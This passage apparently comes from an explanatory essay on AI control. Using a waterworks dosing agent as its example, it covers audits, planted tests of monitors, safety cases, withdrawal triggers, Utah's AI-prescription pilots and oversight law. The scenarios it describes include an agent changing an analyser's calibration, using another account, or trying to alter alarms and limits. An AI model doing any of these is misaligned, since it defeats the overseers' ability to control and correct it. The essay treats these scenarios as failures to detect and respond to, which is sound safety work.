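The two quarterly levels allow for chance variation. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, an audit of 750 actions will contain three or more violations in about 4% of quarters. If the monitor's true miss rate is 20%, it will miss nine or more of 25 tests in about 5% of quarters. If the levels were lower, staff would often look for problems that don't exist, and if they were higher, staff would take longer to discover real ones.

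For most of these measures, action means that a named person finds the cause within a set time. A failed monitor needs a faster response. The control system should withdraw the agent's permission to change anything until the monitor passes its test again. Staff should then search the records back to the last successful test before the failure, because violations during that time would have raised no alert.

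## Deciding when to widen or withdraw autonomy

By this point the waterworks could have simulator results, interlock trials, drill times and audit counts. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the agent change the dose without a person approving each change. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, engineers give their reasons in a safety case, a written argument that uses evidence to support a claim about safety under stated conditions. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

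Pan and colleagues recommend writing a similar document, which they call a reliability case, before an AI system gets more autonomy. It covers the system's intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measurements, tests, monitoring and limits. It also lists the changes that would make the evidence outdated.

### A safety case for the waterworks agent

A short version for the waterworks might look like this:

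| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can adjust pump 2 without approval, and an overdose will reach the public at most once in 10,000 years |
| Conditions | The tested model, prompt and tools; pump 2 only; river conditions that the tests covered |
| Failure | Any breach of the agent's contract, with dangerous breaches counted separately |
| Evidence about the agent | 300,000 simulated changes with no dangerous violation |
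| Evidence about each safeguard | 300 trials of the pump controller, 30 of the analyser and 30 of the hand test, with no failures |
| Evidence that the safeguards fail independently | Inspection of wiring, accounts, keys and calibration records (**weakest link**) |
| Monitoring | Nightly comparison of settings, random audits, planted violations |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, prompt, tools or safeguards |

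Independence is the weakest link because the utility can't test it by counting. Let c be the share of dangerous violations in which something disables both the controller and the analyser, leaving only the hand test, which fails 1 time in 10. The plant meets its target only if

0.73 × [(1 − c) × 1/10,000 + c × 1/10] ≤ 1/10,000

so c can be at most about 1 in 2,700. By the rule of three, it would take about 8,100 dangerous violations without a joint failure to show this. At 0.73 a year, that is 11,000 years. Planted commands would be faster, but they would cover only the joint failures that somebody had thought of.

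The utility therefore has to rely on inspection. An inspector can confirm that nobody can change the limits without a physical key, but might overlook a subtler connection, such as a technician calibrating both the analyser and the hand-test kit with the same faulty solution.

Safety cases can also be done badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers it should have identified, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. People could make the same assumption about an AI agent after a first year without incidents. The waterworks should have an outside reviewer look for reasons the claim might be false, and give that reviewer the authority to reject the case.

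### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is making such a decision in public. Its Office of AI Policy can temporarily adjust or waive a state rule, if the relevant regulator agrees, so that a company can test an AI product. Under one such agreement, software from Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne in adults and prescribes treatment. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

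Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The software can choose only from approved treatments that go on the skin. It must block the request or refer the patient to a physician if there is a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18.

Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule:

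| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

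The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same sequence. (ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.) To advance, the software's decisions must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no hard stops and cause no serious adverse events. The state must also approve each move in writing.

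If the first 100 patients all received correct prescriptions, the rule of three would support an error rate below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it would support a rate below 0.6%.

Utah doesn't require error-free stages, however. If physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the software would still meet the 95% requirement, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. A good system can also fail by chance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in earlier use. If the true agreement rate were exactly 96%, the software would have about a 1 in 5 chance of missing the 95% requirement over 100 patients.

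A staged rollout would reveal little about rare, severe errors, even if every stage went perfectly. If the software seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no such harm among the first 500 patients. If the service went on to treat 100,000 patients, it would seriously harm about ten.

They also wouldn't reveal software errors that the physicians miss. If the reviewers overlook half of the software's errors, 500 apparently correct prescriptions can only support an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate. Having two physicians helps less if both rely on the questionnaire and images that the software used. A patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant would answer the pregnancy question wrongly, and nothing in her file would alert the software or either reviewer.

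Utah has identified a similar problem in its pilot programs for renewing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) warns that records from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, may lack recent laboratory results, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses such as kidney disease. A reviewer who sees only those records is no more likely than the software to notice that a drug has become dangerous.

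In the third stage, most prescriptions get no routine review. If the software made one error in every month's 1,000 prescriptions, a 10% sample would have a 28% chance of missing every error for a year. Reviewing side effects would help only if a patient noticed and reported one. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that such a design makes human review episodic instead of continuous.

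That objection is right about the third stage, but continuous review may not be much better once approvers have seen hundreds of correct prescriptions. The sampling seems defensible for acne because the treatments are low-risk and a bad choice usually affects one person, who can stop using the cream. The Office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, a waterworks needs much stronger evidence before it reduces review.

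Some of Utah's other rules would suit a waterworks well. Companies can propose safety benchmarks, but the state must approve them, and a pilot that misses one can't advance. Companies must also treat a referral to a human as the software working correctly, and the agreements are written so that companies gain nothing from fewer referrals.

### Counting the right cases

An earlier Utah pilot shows why the total number of cases can mislead. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. At first, its software could qualify for less supervision after handling 250 prescriptions in total. The Office now requires 250 in each group of medications. If only 10 of the original 250 had been for heart drugs, and all 10 were correct, the error rate for that group could still have been as high as 26%. With 250 correct prescriptions in the group, the upper limit falls to 1.2%.

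The waterworks should count its stages in the same way. The agent makes 3,000 changes in 15 days, but if the river is muddy only one day in 20, it will take about 300 days to make that many in muddy water. Until then, the waterworks could let the agent act alone when the water is clear and require approval when it is muddy.

The Doctronic pilot has also caused a dispute about when to stop. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board demanded an immediate shutdown, warning that automated renewals bypass important clinical safeguards, but the state kept the pilot running (Medical Economics, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) defends the programme by citing its vetting of companies and strict monitoring.

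The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months of operation. But a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, so this record is evidence about the software and a clinician working together and doesn't show what would happen if the software acted alone. The cases where the two disagreed are more informative, and Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk in those cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

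### Recording failures and checking repairs

Engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to act on evidence that emerges after the agent starts work. Staff record each failure, find its cause, make a correction, and check whether the correction worked. Pan and colleagues adapt this to AI by broadening what counts as a repair to include retraining a model, rewriting a policy and narrowing a permission. Each repair needs evidence that failures became rarer afterwards.

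Suppose a nightly comparison at the waterworks finds that the agent has changed the analyser's calibration. The record should include the model version, the prompt, the tools, the severity and the number of actions the agent had taken since the last failure. If the cause is an account with too many permissions, staff should remove the excess ones. They then replay the situation to confirm that the agent can no longer change the calibration, and watch for similar violations by another route. They shouldn't close the case just because the alerts have stopped, since a broken monitor would also stop them.

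The number of actions is essential because failures can rise while the agent improves. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 disengagements on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars drove much further. Per 1,000 miles, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements and Zoox 0.593, about seven times as many.

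To see whether each company was improving, the researchers fitted the model

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

where α sets the starting rate and β measures the trend. If β is negative, disengagements per mile are becoming rarer, which engineers call reliability growth. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's appeared to fall by 2%, but its disengagements clustered more than the basic model assumes. Once the researchers allowed for this, the fall could have been chance, and they conclude that the honest response would be to keep monitoring. Zoox's rate showed no clear trend.

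A falling rate of minor failures doesn't show that severe ones are falling too. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, and note that disengagements miss dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. Four-year-old disengagement data could not have ruled out a crash like the one in October 2023, when a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, partly because regulators found that it had misrepresented safety information.

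The waterworks can use the same calculation to judge a model update. Suppose the old version made 6,000 changes in a month and committed 6 violations. After the update, the agent also takes over a second pump, makes 12,000 changes and commits 8 violations. The count has risen by a third, but the rate has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500. But if the true rate had stayed at 1 in 1,000, a month with 8 or fewer violations would still happen about 15% of the time. The rate may also have fallen because the second pump is easier to run. The utility has some reason for optimism, but not enough to remove a safeguard.

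In earlier work that was more hopeful about updates, Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, because developers intend each release to outperform the last. They also recognise that performance can decline as data changes. But developers' intentions are not evidence that a release is more reliable, and Rabanser and colleagues measured only small gains in reliability. It is safer to treat an update as a repair that might have failed.

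Some agents also change themselves, for example by saving instructions for later use. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change as a new version with its own tests, and compare failures before and after the change. They would also require a person to confirm any consequential change. For the waterworks agent, the simplest policy is to make its memory read-only during a shift and let staff review proposed additions.

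### Withdrawing autonomy

The safety case should specify in advance what will end the agent's autonomy. In Utah's acne pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure to regulators within 24 hours. Any of these immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and restores physician review of every case. The waterworks could use these triggers:

| Trigger | Response | Condition for return |
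|---|---|---|
| A dangerous dose gets past any safeguard | Agent loses permission to change anything | Cause corrected and safeguards retested |
| Agent uses another account, or tries to change an alarm or limit | Agent loses permission to change anything | Route closed and other routes searched |
| Monitor fails its test, or records are missing | Agent loses permission to change anything | Monitor passes and staff have searched the gap |
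| Model, prompt or tool changes | Staff approve every change | New tests completed and safety case renewed |
| Too many violations in an audit, or too many missed planted tests | Staff investigate within a week | Not needed unless the investigation leads to withdrawal |

The last trigger calls for a milder response because chance alone will sometimes set it off. At the quarterly levels suggested earlier, the audit and the planted tests would together cause at least one false alarm in about 31% of years, even if nothing had changed. Withdrawing autonomy automatically each time would teach staff to ignore the rule. Using a forbidden account is different because chance variation cannot make it acceptable.

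People should set these triggers before the agent starts work because afterwards they'll have reasons to explain failures away. The utility may have cut night staff, the manager may have promised savings, and each violation that caused no harm can seem to show that violations are tolerable. NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. On several flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design was not meant to allow this, but the shuttles returned safely and managers came to accept the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed on Challenger and all seven crew members died.

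There is also a statistical reason to fix the limit in advance. A limit expected to give a false alarm in 4% of quarters will do so only if nobody changes it after seeing the count. If a manager raises the limit whenever the agent exceeds it, the audit can never trigger an alarm.

Fixed triggers carry risks of their own, because withdrawing the agent means running the pump by hand. Staff who haven't dosed manually for a year may do it worse than a faulty agent whose doses the interlocks still limit. The utility should therefore schedule regular manual shifts so that withdrawing the agent remains safe. It should also make withdrawal easier than restoration. Any operator on duty could withdraw the agent's permission, but restoring it would need approval from someone who doesn't manage the plant's budget.

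### What current rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water. A dosing agent could well qualify, since its malfunction could endanger health.

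The Act sets no maximum miss rate for an overseer. A utility could train its approvers and install a stop button but still not know how many dangerous changes the approvers let through. The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as water supply and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A utility should confirm which date now applies.

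The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with Australian and other partner agencies. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance advises operators to keep people involved in decisions, build in ways for the plant to fail safely, and not let large language models make safety decisions. The waterworks design is broadly consistent with this, provided that the interlocks, which contain no AI model, determine what dose is too dangerous to deliver.

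Functional-safety standards are less settled. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a 2024 technical report on using AI in safety functions, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. It divides AI into systems that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, systems that need extra measures, and systems for which no adequate methods are known. A large language model probably falls outside the first group, which is a reason to surround it with conventional safeguards instead of seeking a safety integrity level for the model itself. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the TS 22440 series, which is meant to include requirements.

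An AI system permitted under one set of rules may still need approval under another. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal review. Utah's Office replies that its agreements apply only to state law and don't interfere with federal authority.

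### Whether oversight requirements do harm

Ben Green argues that rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. The requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human overseer as proof of safety. It can also shift blame from the people who chose the system to the employee who failed to catch its mistake.

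The approver experiments support Green's doubts about what people can do. The Tempe crash illustrates how blame can shift to the operator, whose distraction investigators named as the probable cause. A waterworks that cited "a human approves every change" as a reason not to pay for an interlock would be relying on its operator as Uber did.

Still, removing the requirement could leave people with less protection. A company with no duty to keep an overseer might save the salary without buying a better safeguard. People can also notice hazards that no designer anticipated, and a duty to provide a stop control is useful even if approval prompts are not. In Utah, each prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name, so a harmed patient can hold somebody responsible. That gives the physician a reason to insist on changes, though it doesn't make them better at spotting errors.

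Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Agencies would still have human overseers but could no longer assume that having one is enough. At the waterworks, this would mean publishing the approver's measured miss rate and the number of planted tests used to measure it before human approval could count as a safeguard in the safety case.
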